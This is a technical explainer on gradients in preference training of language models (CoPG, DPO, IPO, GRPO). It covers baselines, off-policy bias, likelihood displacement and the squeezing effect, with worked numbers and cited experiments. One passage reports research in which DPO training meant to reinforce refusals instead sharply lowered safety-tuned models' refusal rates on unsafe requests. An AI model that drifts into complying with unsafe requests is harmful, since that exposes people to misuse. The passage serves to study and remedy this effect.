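The support condition is also hard to meet, because many preference datasets contain only two responses per prompt. If those are summaries A and B, the loss fixes the ratio of their probabilities but does not determine the probability of a third summary, C.

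### Which baselines work?

When both responses come from the same μ, the expected CoPG gradient is

2E_μ[(R_τ(y) − b)s(y)], with b = E_μ[R_τ(y)].

This is a non-contrastive formula whose baseline is the mean penalised reward of the data. Flet-Berliac and colleagues conclude that the baseline must take this value when the samples are off-policy. For a softmax policy, any other value adds a multiple of μ − π to the update, which is then no longer the gradient of the same objective.

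A weaker condition is enough to make π* a stationary point: the baseline b can be any weighted average of the penalised rewards, including their average under the current policy. At π* every response has the same penalised reward, so b equals that value and the update is zero. For a softmax policy with one logit per response, the update is zero only at π*. A zero update requires R_τ(y) − b to be proportional to π(y)/μ(y), and so to have the same sign for every response. Since the weighted average of R_τ(y) − b is zero, it must be zero for every response.

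The data mean is the practical choice because one other response from the dataset gives an unbiased estimate of it, while estimating the current policy's mean requires new samples.

This also helps explain why the offline version of PPO that Ethayarajh and colleagues tested worked as well as it did. Its fixed rewards of +1 and −1 average to zero over each pair, so, apart from the penalty, they supplied the right baseline.

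### Three arms and a misleading dataset

Flet-Berliac and colleagues tested CoPG on a problem with three actions, whose rewards were 2.5, 2 and 1. The reference policy was uniform and the penalty strength was 0.5. They sampled 10,000 pairs of actions, one from μ₁ = (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) and one from μ₂ = (0.05, 0.05, 0.9), so both distributions mostly produced the worst action. The best policy is π* ≈ (0.705, 0.260, 0.035).

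The effect of the baseline is easiest to see by starting at this optimum. The best arm's reward of 2.5 falls by a penalty of 0.5 × log(0.705 × 3) ≈ 0.375, leaving 2.125. The other two arms also come to 2.125, because they are so much less likely that their penalties are smaller or negative. A non-contrastive update without a baseline, on data from μ₁, pushes the logits by

2.125 × (μ₁ − π*) ≈ (−1.29, −0.13, +1.41).

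The non-contrastive update moves the policy from the optimum towards the worst arm only because that arm is common in the data. The contrastive gradient is zero for every pair, so it has no noise here either. Importance sampling would correct the non-contrastive update's mean, but it would weight each sample of the best arm by about 7 under μ₁ and 14 under μ₂.

The experiment compared four methods by their regret, the amount by which the penalised objective falls short of its maximum. CoPG reached zero regret. IPO and the policy gradient with a value baseline settled on biased solutions, and the policy gradient without a baseline ended up worse than the starting policy. Solving for the policies at which the expected updates vanish shows how large these differences are:

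| Method | Arm 1 (reward 2.5) | Arm 2 (reward 2) | Arm 3 (reward 1) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| CoPG | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Policy gradient, value baseline | 0.81 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| IPO | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Policy gradient, no baseline | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.64 |

The value baseline comes close to the optimum but misses it because the experiment used the policy's average reward before the penalty. At the optimum, that average is 2.32, compared with 2.125 after the penalty. Every arm therefore gets a weight of −0.19, and the update pushes the policy away from the data and past the optimum. Including the penalty in the average would have made π* stationary, so the result is evidence against this particular baseline and does not show that the second gradient is necessary.

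IPO's bias comes from its labels. These came from Bradley-Terry probabilities, which turn the reward gap of 1.5 between the best and worst arms into a winning probability of only 0.82. The same τ therefore keeps IPO closer to the reference, as in the library example. Baselines do not contribute to this bias, because IPO is contrastive.

### Summaries and released models

In a larger test, Flet-Berliac and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B to summarise Reddit posts. They trained a Bradley-Terry reward model on human comparisons and treated it as the true reward, although it agreed with only 72.8 per cent of the held-out validation comparisons. They then trained CoPG, DPO and IPO for two epochs on the same fixed pairs of summaries. CoPG used the reward values, while DPO and IPO used only which summary in each pair had the higher reward.

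Separate sweeps over the penalty strength for each method gave best values of 0.06 for CoPG, 0.1 for DPO and 0.01 for IPO. In new runs with these settings, scored on 1,024 validation prompts, CoPG reached the highest reward and did so fastest. IPO came second and DPO last. On another dataset, of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, CoPG also obtained more reward than IPO or DPO at the same divergence from the reference policy.

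CoPG worked well for penalties from 0.03 to 0.1, but below that range its reward dropped during training. The researchers could not see the drop in the validation loss and found it only when they generated new summaries and scored them.

All three methods are contrastive, so the comparison does not test the value of the second gradient. It does suggest that the size of the reward gap is useful. Flet-Berliac and colleagues say DPO came last because it would need several rankings of the same pair to recover the true reward. But if the summary with the higher reward always wins, as their relabelling implies, repeated rankings add nothing. They would help DPO only if the labels were drawn at random with the Bradley-Terry probabilities.

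Cohere, where CoPG was developed, has since used it to train a released model. According to the model's technical report, *Command A* (2025), Cohere optimised both learned rewards and rewards from automatic checkers with a version of CoPG that accepts two or more responses per prompt. Cohere used it mostly on fixed datasets and on fresh samples. The runs on fresh samples were equivalent to RLOO, so only the runs on fixed datasets relied on CoPG's ability to learn from samples that do not come from the current policy.

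### A gap in the proof for IPO-MD

The mean score also affects a result about the preference game. Let μ_β ∝ π^(1−β)π_ref^β be the normalised mixture that supplies both responses in IPO-MD but only the opponent's in Nash-MD-PG. Calandriello and colleagues showed that the two algorithms share a fixed point, the policy that satisfies

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)exp(p(y ≻ μ_β)/τ).

They also showed that the mixture formed from this policy is the Nash equilibrium of the game with a stronger penalty, τ/(1 − β).

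Their Proposition 5.1 compares the gradients away from the fixed point. It says that both algorithms average the same quantity,

g(y) = s(y)(p(y ≻ μ_β) − ½ − τu(y)),

over y from π for Nash-MD-PG and over y from μ_β for IPO-MD, apart from a factor of 2/τ. (The proposition itself omits the ½, which the proof includes. The omission is harmless under π but not under the mixture.)

In the preprint, the proof for IPO-MD relies on E[s(y)] being zero under μ_β. It treats ∇log μ_β as (1 − β)∇log π, but normalising the mixture introduces a constant that also depends on the policy's parameters. For a softmax policy the mean score is μ_β − π, which is generally not zero when β is above zero. The correct expected direction for IPO-MD is therefore proportional to

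E[s(y)(p(y ≻ μ_β) − ½ − τu(y) + τū)], where ū = E[u(y)] and both averages are over μ_β.

The extra term, τū, is the penalty on the comparison response. It drops out on-policy, but it matters under the mixture.

The two methods still share a fixed point after the correction. At this point, p(y ≻ μ_β) − τu(y) equals the same constant c for every response. Averaging over the mixture gives c = ½ − τū, because a distribution's average preference over itself is ½. The bracket in the corrected formula is therefore c − ½ + τū = 0. Nash-MD-PG's gradient is also zero, because its bracket is constant and its samples come from π.

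Under the preprint's formula, by contrast, IPO-MD would move away from this point. For the library summaries with τ = 0.1 and β = 0.125, B has a probability of 0.575 at the fixed point and 0.498 under the mixture. The mean score is then 0.078, and the preprint's formula gives an average g of −0.004 instead of zero, which would raise B's probability further.

Sampling whole responses from the exact mixture is not feasible, so in their experiments Calandriello and colleagues mixed the two models' predictions one token at a time, which produces a different distribution. A contrastive update still works with this approximation because it only requires both responses to come from the same distribution. Its fixed point becomes the best reply to that distribution.

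### Group-relative REINFORCE as an off-policy method

Systems that train reasoning models often use responses from slightly outdated policies, because response generation and model updates run at different speeds. In *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025) derived the usual update for groups of responses without assuming that the samples come from the current policy.

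Their derivation begins with a penalised objective whose reference is the current policy itself. The solution satisfies a condition on every pair: the reward gap must equal τ times the change in the pair's log-odds. Squaring the violations and adding them up over all pairs in a group gives a loss like CoPG's. Before the first step all the log-ratios are zero, so one gradient step is proportional to

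(1/G) Σᵢ (Rᵢ − R̄)sᵢ,

where R̄ is the group's mean reward. This is REINFORCE with a group-mean baseline. The next step starts again with the updated policy as the reference.

Moving the reference in this way removes the guarantee that CoPG has. Yao and colleagues give an example with three arms whose rewards are 0, 0.8 and 1, and data that contain them in proportions 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The average reward in the data is 0.58, so the expected push on the logits is

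(0.3 × −0.58, 0.6 × 0.22, 0.1 × 0.42) = (−0.174, 0.132, 0.042).

The push is the same at every step, and the policy converges to the second-best arm because that arm is common in the data. This happens even though the baseline is correct and the update can be written entirely in terms of pairs. CoPG with a fixed uniform reference and τ = 0.1 would start in the same direction, but its penalty would grow as the policy moved, and it would end with 88 per cent of the probability on the best arm.

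Flet-Berliac and colleagues say that the RLOO gradient is safe to use off-policy. This holds when the reward includes a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference policy. Some developers leave out this penalty when training reasoning models, and Yao and colleagues left it out in their GRPO experiments.

Yao and colleagues suggest two kinds of remedy: limiting how far each update moves the policy, and reweighting the training samples. In their example, giving each arm equal weight changes the push to (−0.20, 0.07, 0.13), which favours the best arm.

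They tested the first remedy by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with data of varying staleness. GRPO normally combines importance ratios with clipping. Removing the ratios but keeping the clipping made almost no difference, whereas plain REINFORCE without clipping collapsed. Clipping was therefore evidently what kept training stable. Widening the range of allowed ratios from the usual 0.8–1.2 to 0.4–3 sped up training without making it unstable, except when all the data came from the initial model.

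Some methods use the non-zero mean score deliberately. Asymmetric REINFORCE lowers the group-mean baseline by a small amount δ. On fresh data, this changes only the variance. Yao and colleagues show that on older data it also adds δ times the samples' average score to the update, which pulls the policy towards the distribution that produced them. The same effect drove the three-arm policy towards its worst arm, but with a small δ and data from a recent policy, it mildly restrains the update.

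Yao and colleagues do not prove that such methods improve the policy or converge, and their experiments used only data from earlier versions of the model being trained. Data written by people or by other models may be much further from the current policy, and a penalty that keeps the model close to a fixed reference policy matters more with such data.

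## What side effects come from pushing one response down while raising the other?

A contrastive step is only sure to widen the gap between two responses. The preferred response can lose probability as long as the dispreferred one loses more, and the lost probability goes to responses that nobody compared. Researchers have seen this with fixed datasets and, since 2025, with GRPO, which trains a model on its own samples. It is often harmless, but in one experiment it more than halved the rate at which a model refused unsafe requests.

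### What one step does to each response

Let s⁺ and s⁻ be the scores of the preferred and dispreferred responses. A contrastive step moves the parameters by a small multiple of s⁺ − s⁻. To first order, the log-probability of any response changes by the dot product of its own score with that movement. Leaving out the common multiple, the changes are

preferred: ‖s⁺‖² − s⁺·s⁻

dispreferred: s⁺·s⁻ − ‖s⁻‖²

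and the gap between them grows by ‖s⁺ − s⁻‖², which cannot be negative. Suppose that ‖s⁺‖² = 1, ‖s⁻‖² = 4 and s⁺·s⁻ = 1.5. The table splits the contrastive step into its two halves.

| Step | Preferred | Dispreferred | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the preferred response only | +1 | +1.5 | −0.5 |
| Lower the dispreferred response only | −1.5 | −4 | +2.5 |
| Both (contrastive) | −0.5 | −2.5 | +2 |

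If the multiple is 0.1, the contrastive step lowers the probability of the preferred response by about 5 per cent and that of the dispreferred response by about 22 per cent.

A non-contrastive step on the preferred response always raises that response's log-probability, to first order, because the change is proportional to the squared length of its gradient. In this example, the step raises the dispreferred response even more. A non-contrastive step that lowers the dispreferred response also lowers the preferred one, by three times as much as the contrastive step does. The fall in the preferred response therefore comes from the negative weight on the dispreferred one. Non-contrastive policy gradients also use negative weights whenever a sampled response scores below its baseline.

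Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, call this coupling gradient entanglement. The probabilities of the two responses can move apart as intended, both fall, or both rise. The dot product s⁺·s⁻ can exceed at most one of the two squared lengths, so the preferred response falls only if the dispreferred one has the longer score. Yuan and colleagues often found this in their experiments. If the preferred response has the longer score, the dispreferred one may rise instead, which is worse when the aim is to stop a model from producing something.

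The same dot product can reduce the variance of a contrastive estimate. Subtracting s⁻ from s⁺ cancels the directions the two responses share, and the preferred response would have gained probability along those directions.

### Why similar responses are the problem

This fall could not occur in the earlier example, which had one logit per summary, because the update there changes the preferred response's log-probability by 1 − π(y⁺) + π(y⁻), which is never negative. The fall can occur only when responses share parameters, as they do in a language model.

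Yuan and colleagues analyzed the case where two responses differ by a single token in the middle. The gradients for the tokens before the difference cancel. The preferred token gains probability, but the tokens that both responses share after it can lose probability. Suppose the next token has probability 0.9 after the preferred word and 0.7 after the dispreferred one, and that one shared logit controls both. The derivative of the token's log-probability with respect to that logit is one minus its probability, which is 0.1 in the preferred response and 0.3 in the dispreferred one. The update subtracts the second from the first, so the net gradient is −0.2 and the token becomes less likely in both responses. The longer the shared ending, the more these losses add up.

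They tested this on GPT-2 small, a 2019 model, by training it with DPO to label the sentiment of short messages. When the whole response was "Positive" or "Negative", the correct label gained probability. When the same extra words followed both labels, the correct response lost probability, and it lost more when the ending was longer.

Shared wording is not a reliable warning sign in real datasets, though. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, who named the fall "likelihood displacement", looked for a measure that predicts it. Their centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score adds up the model's internal vectors over the tokens of each response, giving H⁺ and H⁻, and computes

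CHES = H⁺·H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖².

The CHES score is the first-order fall of the preferred response, calculated with hidden vectors in place of scores. Computing it takes one pass through the data and no gradients. Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback, a collection of chatbot answers, by CHES score and trained models with DPO on sets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The preferred responses rose in the sets with low CHES scores and fell in those with high scores, with larger falls at higher scores. Ranking the pairs by how many edits separate the two texts barely predicted these changes.

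In pairs with high CHES scores, the dispreferred response was often longer than the preferred one. This fits the condition on score lengths, since a longer response usually has a longer score. *DPO-Shift* (2025) also found the fall on held-out test data.

### Where the probability goes

Razin and colleagues also reduced the problem to a single prompt with one-token answers. Each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement. After ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answers, they trained each model with DPO on one pair. The table shows the largest fall during training, averaged over ten prompts.

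| Model | Preferred over dispreferred | Probability of the preferred answer | Answers that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes, and No with a leading space |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah, no |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of Yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never, sure |

The third row is harmless because the model's answer is still yes. In the other rows, some probability went to answers with the opposite meaning. The researchers saw similar results with IPO and in models trained without the initial fine-tuning.

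Their explanation concerns the vectors that a model uses to turn its hidden state into token probabilities. Training on a pair moves the hidden state along the difference between the two tokens' vectors, and the tokens that gain most are those whose vectors point the same way. Imagine a single direction that runs from disagreement to agreement, on which Yes sits at +1, No at −1 and Never at −2. Preferring No to Never moves the hidden state by −1 − (−2) = +1, towards agreement. If the model answers No with probability 0.85, Yes with 0.10 and Never with 0.05, the average position is −0.85, and the log-probabilities change in proportion to

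No: −0.15, Never: −1.15, Yes: +1.85.

The comparison contained the information that No is less emphatic than Never, and the model generalised it in the wrong direction.

The same thing can happen with whole responses. Razin and colleagues took two models that already refused most unsafe requests, had each generate two responses to every request in a safety benchmark, and trained them with DPO to prefer refusals. For more than 70 per cent of the requests, both responses were refusals, so a reward model picked the better one. On the training requests, the refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma-2B-IT, with similar falls on test requests. The training had no competing goal of helpfulness that could explain the drop. Refusal rates also fell when the models trained only on pairs of two refusals or only on pairs of two compliant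 answers.

### The squeezing effect

A separate mechanism depends on how unlikely the dispreferred response already is. In a policy with one logit per response, lowering one response on its own raises each other response's logit in proportion to that other response's probability, so the most likely of them gains the most. In the table, the dispreferred response starts at only 0.01.

| Response | Before | After lowering the dispreferred response only | After a contrastive step |
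|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely response | 0.900 | 0.957 | 0.821 |
| Preferred response | 0.060 | 0.028 | 0.149 |
| Another response | 0.030 | 0.013 | 0.027 |
| Dispreferred response | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.003 |

The preferred response lost half its probability, even though the dispreferred one already had a probability near zero. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes this squeezing effect as part of a wider account of how fine-tuning on one response changes a model's other predictions. When the effect is repeated many times, the model almost always produces one of a few responses, whether or not people like them.

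In the table, raising the preferred response in the same step prevents the squeeze, because the terms that favour the most likely response cancel. In a language model, they cancel only where the two responses share a context. After the responses diverge, training lowers the probability of each token of the dispreferred response in a context that the preferred response never reaches, with no matching upward push.

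*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that take images as well as text, traces the squeeze to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model already finds unlikely. DPO makes the squeeze worse by giving these responses too much weight. The weight is meant to shrink for pairs the model already gets right, but it depends on how far the probabilities have moved since the start of training, so a response that was unlikely from the beginning still gets full weight.

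### What fresh samples correct

A fixed dataset contains no response that could stop the drift. If training on "No" and "Never" makes "Yes" more likely, the dataset still contains only "No" and "Never", so each further pass pushes in the same direction until the pair's weight in the update falls to near zero.

With fresh samples, Yes starts to appear in the comparisons. Suppose people always prefer No to Never, and either of them to Yes. Preferring No to Never still moves the hidden state by +1, but preferring No to Yes moves it by −2, and preferring Never to Yes moves it by −3. The average movement over pairs drawn from the example policy is −0.285, away from agreement, so No and Never become more likely and Yes becomes less likely. If Yes is too rare to be sampled at first, training makes it more common until the comparisons that include it outweigh the rest, which happens in this example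 when Yes is about half as common as Never.

Fresh sampling also weakens the squeezing effect, because a policy rarely draws responses that have low probability. Lowering the probability of a common response is much safer. If the dispreferred response in the last table had been the one at 0.90, lowering it alone would have reduced it to 0.886 and raised the other three.

The important factor is continued sampling during training. In the refusal experiment, the models wrote their own training responses, but only once, before training began. Repeating the experiment with new responses sampled at every step would test the argument directly.

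Fresh samples correct the drift over many steps but don't prevent it in each step. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, measured this for GRPO on mathematics problems. They sampled eight answers per question and kept the questions with both right and wrong answers. For each of these, they made a single update, measured the change in the right answers' log-probability, and then reset the model. For many questions the right answers gained very little, and with a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model a significant share of them lost probability. Removing the negative weights usually made the gains much larger, though with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B some right answers gained less without them.

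The wrong answers behind the smallest gains were often nearly right. One listed every odd prime below 30 except the last, and so counted eight instead of nine. Others gave the correct answer in the wrong format. GRPO penalizes every token of such an answer equally, including those in its correct steps.

The effect can grow over a long run. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, trained Qwen models of 3 and 7 billion parameters to answer questions with a search engine. In the run they describe in most detail, the log-probability of correct responses stayed flat at first, then fell slowly from about step 60 while the reward was still rising. After step 120 it dropped sharply and the gradients exploded. By step 140, about 60 per cent of the wrong responses began with a search that found the same documents as a correct response, so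 the update was penalising good searches.

A falling log-probability does not prove that negative weights caused the collapse. A policy that learns many new correct responses must give less probability to each old one, which could explain some of the slow phase. PPO also lowers the probability of bad responses, yet it is comparatively stable on the same task. Other researchers attribute the collapse to small differences between the software that generates responses and the software that trains on them.

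### What negative gradients contribute

Dropping the downward push would avoid all this, but would discard useful information. For a fresh pair, E[s(y) + s(y')] = 0, so

E[s(winner)] = −E[s(loser)].

Raising the winners and lowering the losers contribute equally to the average preference gradient, so either alone points in the right direction on average. The same holds for right and wrong answers to a question with a checkable solution. Training only on right answers is a policy gradient without a baseline, and training only on wrong ones is a policy gradient with a baseline of 1. For a model that succeeds nine times in ten, training only on wrong answers is therefore less noisy, with about a ninth of the variance if score lengths are unrelated to correctness and the gradient is small. For a model that succeeds once in ten, training only on right answers has the same advantage.

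With a fixed dataset, raising good responses and lowering bad ones no longer have matching effects, and which helps more depends on how likely the good responses already are. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) compared methods on small decision problems, synthetic language tasks and full-scale preference datasets. Methods that sample from the current policy or lower the probability of some responses generally beat those that only raise the probability of good ones. The advantage was greatest when the best responses were unlikely under the reference policy. When they were already likely, ordinary fine-tuning on good responses could be enough.

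Tajwar and colleagues explain this by how the methods distribute probability. Methods that only raise responses push the policy to cover every good response in the data, whereas a downward push lets it quickly concentrate probability on a few of them. This concentration is an advantage if those few responses are good, but is hard to distinguish from squeezing if they are not. Their category of negative gradients includes PPO and REINFORCE as well as DPO, so the results support lowering bad responses in general but provide little evidence about doing so in pairs.

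*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separated the two halves of DPO's gradient. Raising the preferred responses accounted for most of DPO's effect on prompts like those in the training data. Lowering the dispreferred responses had a clear effect only later in training and on unfamiliar prompts, which suggests that lowering them may help DPO generalise better than fine-tuning on good responses alone.

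In their GRPO experiments, Deng, Ren and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with and without the negative weights, which gives a rough measure of how much those weights help. The model's average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 19.1 to 41.1 with both kinds of weight and to 39.8 with positive weights only, so positive weights alone gave 94 per cent of the improvement. The comparison slightly misstates the value of the wrong answers, because removing them from GRPO also changes how much each question counts. Without them, a question with success rate p keeps only about 1 − p of its expected gradient, so easy questions contribute almost nothing.

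### Remedies and what they do to the contrast

Most remedies give the two scores different weights. If the step is d⁺s⁺ − d⁻s⁻, it can be rewritten as

d⁻(s⁺ − s⁻) + (d⁺ − d⁻)s⁺,

a contrastive step plus a non-contrastive step on the preferred response. With the numbers used at the start, the preferred response rises if d⁺/d⁻ is above 1.5, and the dispreferred one falls if the ratio is below 2.67.

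| Update | d⁺ | d⁻ | Preferred | Dispreferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −2.5 |
| Likelihood term of 1 added | 2 | 1 | +0.5 | −1 |
| Likelihood term of 2 added | 3 | 1 | +1.5 | +0.5 |
| Negative weight halved | 1 | 0.5 | +0.25 | −0.5 |

The simplest remedy is to add a language-modelling term for the preferred response, as the original SLiC did. Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on summaries of Reddit posts with ten preference losses. With DPO, both responses usually became less likely. The four losses that included such a term consistently made the preferred response more likely. The term's strength is hard to set in advance, because the weight on DPO's update shrinks as the margin grows, while the weight on the added term does not. Late in training, the combined update can become almost entirely non-contrastive and make the dispreferred response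 more likely too.

Yuan and colleagues also suggest setting d⁺/d⁻ to ‖s⁻‖/‖s⁺‖, which scales both scores to the same length. In the example, this ratio is 2. To first order, this choice never lowers the probability of the preferred response or raises that of the dispreferred one, by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, but it requires a separate gradient for each response.

All of these weightings bring back a term that the contrast had cancelled. In the earlier example of two summaries that both begin with "The", the contrastive step correctly left the first word alone. Each update with unequal weights makes "The" more likely, although nothing in the comparison justifies this. The extra term is less of a concern on fresh samples, because raising the winners follows the preference gradient on average, so the term mainly changes the noise and weakens the KL penalty relative to the preferences. On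 a fixed dataset, it also pulls the policy towards imitating whoever wrote the preferred responses.

Anchored losses let the weights adjust themselves by giving each response its own target. SPPO is one example, and in the Reddit experiments it raised the preferred response and lowered the other. *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning* proposes another, called MIO. With u⁺ and u⁻ for the two log-ratios and σ again the logistic function, its weights are

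d⁺ = 1 − 1.5σ(u⁺) and d⁻ = 0.5σ(u⁻).

Under MIO, both responses can still fall at the first training step, as they can under DPO, although the paper says that MIO rules this out. Both weights start at 0.25, which makes that step exactly contrastive. MIO's advantage comes in later steps. If the log-ratios of the preferred and dispreferred responses have dropped to −0.5 and −2.5, their weights become 0.43 and 0.04, and the next step raises the preferred response. DPO would still weight both equally and lower the preferred response further. MIO stops raising the preferred response once its probability is twice the reference value, whatever happens to the other response.

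Other methods reduce the penalty only where it does harm. For GRPO, Deng, Ren and colleagues estimate how strongly each token of a wrong answer pulls down the probability of right answers, then shrink or remove the penalty only on the tokens that do so most. Right answers gained more probability with this change in every test of a single update, and average benchmark scores rose by 0.8 to 2.4 points in five training runs. The largest gain, for a 3-billion-parameter model, came almost entirely from two small contest sets, and its average on the other three benchmarks fell by 1.2 points.

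For search agents, Deng, Li and colleagues leave GRPO's weights unchanged and add a penalty whenever an action in a response with at least average reward loses probability. A weak penalty delayed the collapse from about step 200 to step 220, and one twenty times stronger prevented it. With the 7-billion-parameter base model, average accuracy on seven question-answering benchmarks was 48.0 per cent, up from 35.0 per cent for the best published checkpoint before the collapse. The penalty also keeps the policy close to its previous version, which may explain some of the stability.

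Yao and colleagues show that a system can discard some of a group's bad responses and preserve the contrast if it recomputes the mean reward from the remaining responses, because the update is still a sum over pairs. Giving good responses extra weight while keeping the old mean adds a non-contrastive pull towards them. Both approaches worked well on school mathematics problems. On a larger set of mathematics problems, giving good responses extra weight produced higher reward than GRPO at a similar distance from the initial model.

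Filtering the pairs in advance leaves the loss fully contrastive. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues kept only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, and the refusal rate rose instead of falling. Keeping up to 15 per cent worked about as well, but the refusal rate fell again when they kept more, so filtering on this dataset meant discarding at least 85 per cent of the pairs. Adding a likelihood term to the loss on the full dataset also prevented the drop, but raised refusals less.

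## How much data does the second gradient save?

On tasks where researchers have measured the noise, the variance formulas imply that a contrastive update needs a little over half as many pairs as a non-contrastive one to estimate the gradient equally well. Experiments with language models don't confirm or refute this figure, because they change the penalty, the learning rate or the batch along with the gradient. Some of them also suggest that something other than noise limited training.

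### Three costs

Most of the work in preference training is generating responses from the policy, having a person or a model judge them, and running a backward pass for each response the policy learns from. The backward pass computes the gradient of the response's log-probability.

| Update | Responses | Judgements | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-contrastive, one pair | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Contrastive, one pair | 2 | 1 | 2 |
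| Non-contrastive, two pairs | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Using the second gradient doubles the number of backward passes but requires no more responses or judgements, whereas adding a second pair doubles all three. If people do the judging, an extra backward pass costs almost nothing by comparison. If a small model judges short responses, backward passes may be a large part of the total cost. With a fixed dataset, the developer already has the responses and judgements, so the question is how much more the model can learn from them.

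### From variance to data

Suppose that a batch contains one pair from each of n prompts. Let W be the variance of the non-contrastive estimate within a prompt, rW the variance of the contrastive estimate, and c₁ the variation in the true gradient from prompt to prompt. The expected squared errors are (c₁ + W)/n and (c₁ + rW)/n, so the contrastive update reaches the same accuracy with a fraction

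(c₁ + rW)/(c₁ + W)

of the pairs. If the prompts all had the same gradient, this fraction would be r, the variance ratio derived earlier. The more the prompts differ, the closer it gets to 1, because only more prompts can reduce the error that comes from c₁.

Among the five tasks Gong and colleagues measured, prompts differed most in base conversion, where a model rewrites numbers in another base. In units of c₁, the contrastive variance is 7.2 and the non-contrastive variance is about 13.5, assuming that the average gradient over all prompts is small compared with the noise. The fraction is then 8.2/14.5, or 0.57.

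| Cost of the same accuracy | Non-contrastive | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 1,000 | 569 |
| Responses | 2,000 | 1,138 |
| Judgements | 1,000 | 569 |
| Backward passes | 1,000 | 1,138 |

In base conversion, the second gradient saves 43 per cent of the responses and judgements and adds 14 per cent to the backward passes. The saving is larger on GSM8K, where differences between prompts hardly matter and 502 contrastive pairs would be enough. Drawing several pairs from each prompt reduces the saving, because averaging has already removed much of the noise within each prompt. With eight pairs per prompt in base conversion, the saving falls to 29 per cent.

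The time saved depends on how training time divides between generation and backward passes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, puts generation at 60 per cent of training time for GRPO, which computes a gradient for every response. If backward passes took all of the remaining 40 per cent, a contrastive pair would take 2 units of time and a non-contrastive pair 1.6. The base-conversion run would then take 71 per cent as long with the second gradient as without it, and the two methods would take equal time if the contrastive one needed 80 per cent as many pairs.

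These savings are relative to a method that generates two responses and learns from one. In the same task, the contrastive pair would need 73 per cent more prompts than a method that learns from both responses and uses the exact mean reward as the baseline for each.

A more accurate gradient also does not guarantee a better model from the same data. Halving the variance may make little difference if the learning rate is low enough for noise to average out over many steps, or if the preference model's errors limit the result. Measuring the effect requires training runs.

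### The summarisation experiment

Calandriello and colleagues compared six methods that train on fresh samples. Each started with the same 770-million-parameter policy, already fine-tuned on summaries of Reddit posts, and trained it on articles from XSum, a summarisation dataset. Five of the methods used a 3-billion-parameter preference model to compare pairs of summaries, and the sixth, an ordinary policy gradient labelled RL in the paper, used a reward model of the same size. At the default 32 prompts per step and 30,000 steps, a full run with the preference model used 960,000 pairs.

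They saved each model every 2,000 steps and measured its win rate against a fixed RL model on 2,000 validation prompts. They then chose the best settings and checkpoint for each method and reran it with three random seeds. Every pair of methods therefore gave nine comparisons, each on 2,000 prompts outside the validation set and judged by Google's PaLM 2. The table gives average win rates, with the standard deviation over the nine comparisons in brackets.

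| Method | Gradient passes through | Win rate against Nash-MD-PG, % | Win rate against RL, % | τ | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online IPO | both responses | 62.1 (3.0) | 79.1 (1.2) | 1 | 0.0001 |
| IPO-MD | both responses | 60.8 (2.6) | 77.8 (0.4) | 1 | 0.0001 |
| Online SLiC | both responses | 52.1 (2.9) | 72.8 (1.0) | 10 | 0.0001 |
| Online DPO | both responses | 52.0 (4.1) | 72.7 (2.0) | 5 | 0.0001 |
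| Nash-MD-PG | the sampled response | – | 72.9 (2.0) | 0.008 | 0.00003 |
| RL | the sampled response | 27.1 (2.0) | – | 0.05 | 0.0001 |

Online IPO clearly beat Nash-MD-PG, its closest non-contrastive relative. Online DPO and online SLiC also use the second gradient, but their leads over Nash-MD-PG are within the noise, which suggests that the second gradient does not explain online IPO's win. Online IPO beat each of those two 60.8 per cent of the time, almost the same margin as against Nash-MD-PG. DPO and SLiC may have gained from the second gradient and lost as much from having a different objective, but the experiment cannot separate the two effects. The widest gap between neighbours in the ranking is between the two non-contrastive methods, with Nash-MD-PG beating RL 72.9 per cent of the time.

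The tuned settings make the comparison harder to interpret. At the fixed point of IPO or Nash-MD-PG, a penalty of τ limits the change in the odds between two summaries to a factor of exp(1/τ), because winning probabilities cannot differ by more than 1. That factor is 2.7 for Online IPO and about 10⁵⁴ for Nash-MD-PG, so the two methods were moving toward very different policies. Nash-MD-PG's τ of 0.008 is also outside the range of 0.1 to 10 that Calandriello and colleagues describe searching, which suggests that they tuned it separately.

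Nash-MD-PG's learning rate was less than a third of Online IPO's, and it used a mixed opponent. IPO-MD drew both summaries from the same kind of mixture and still won 60.8 per cent of the time, so the mixture alone probably does not explain the gap. Choosing the best checkpoint also complicates the comparison, because a method that peaks early and then deteriorates can score as well as one that improves steadily.

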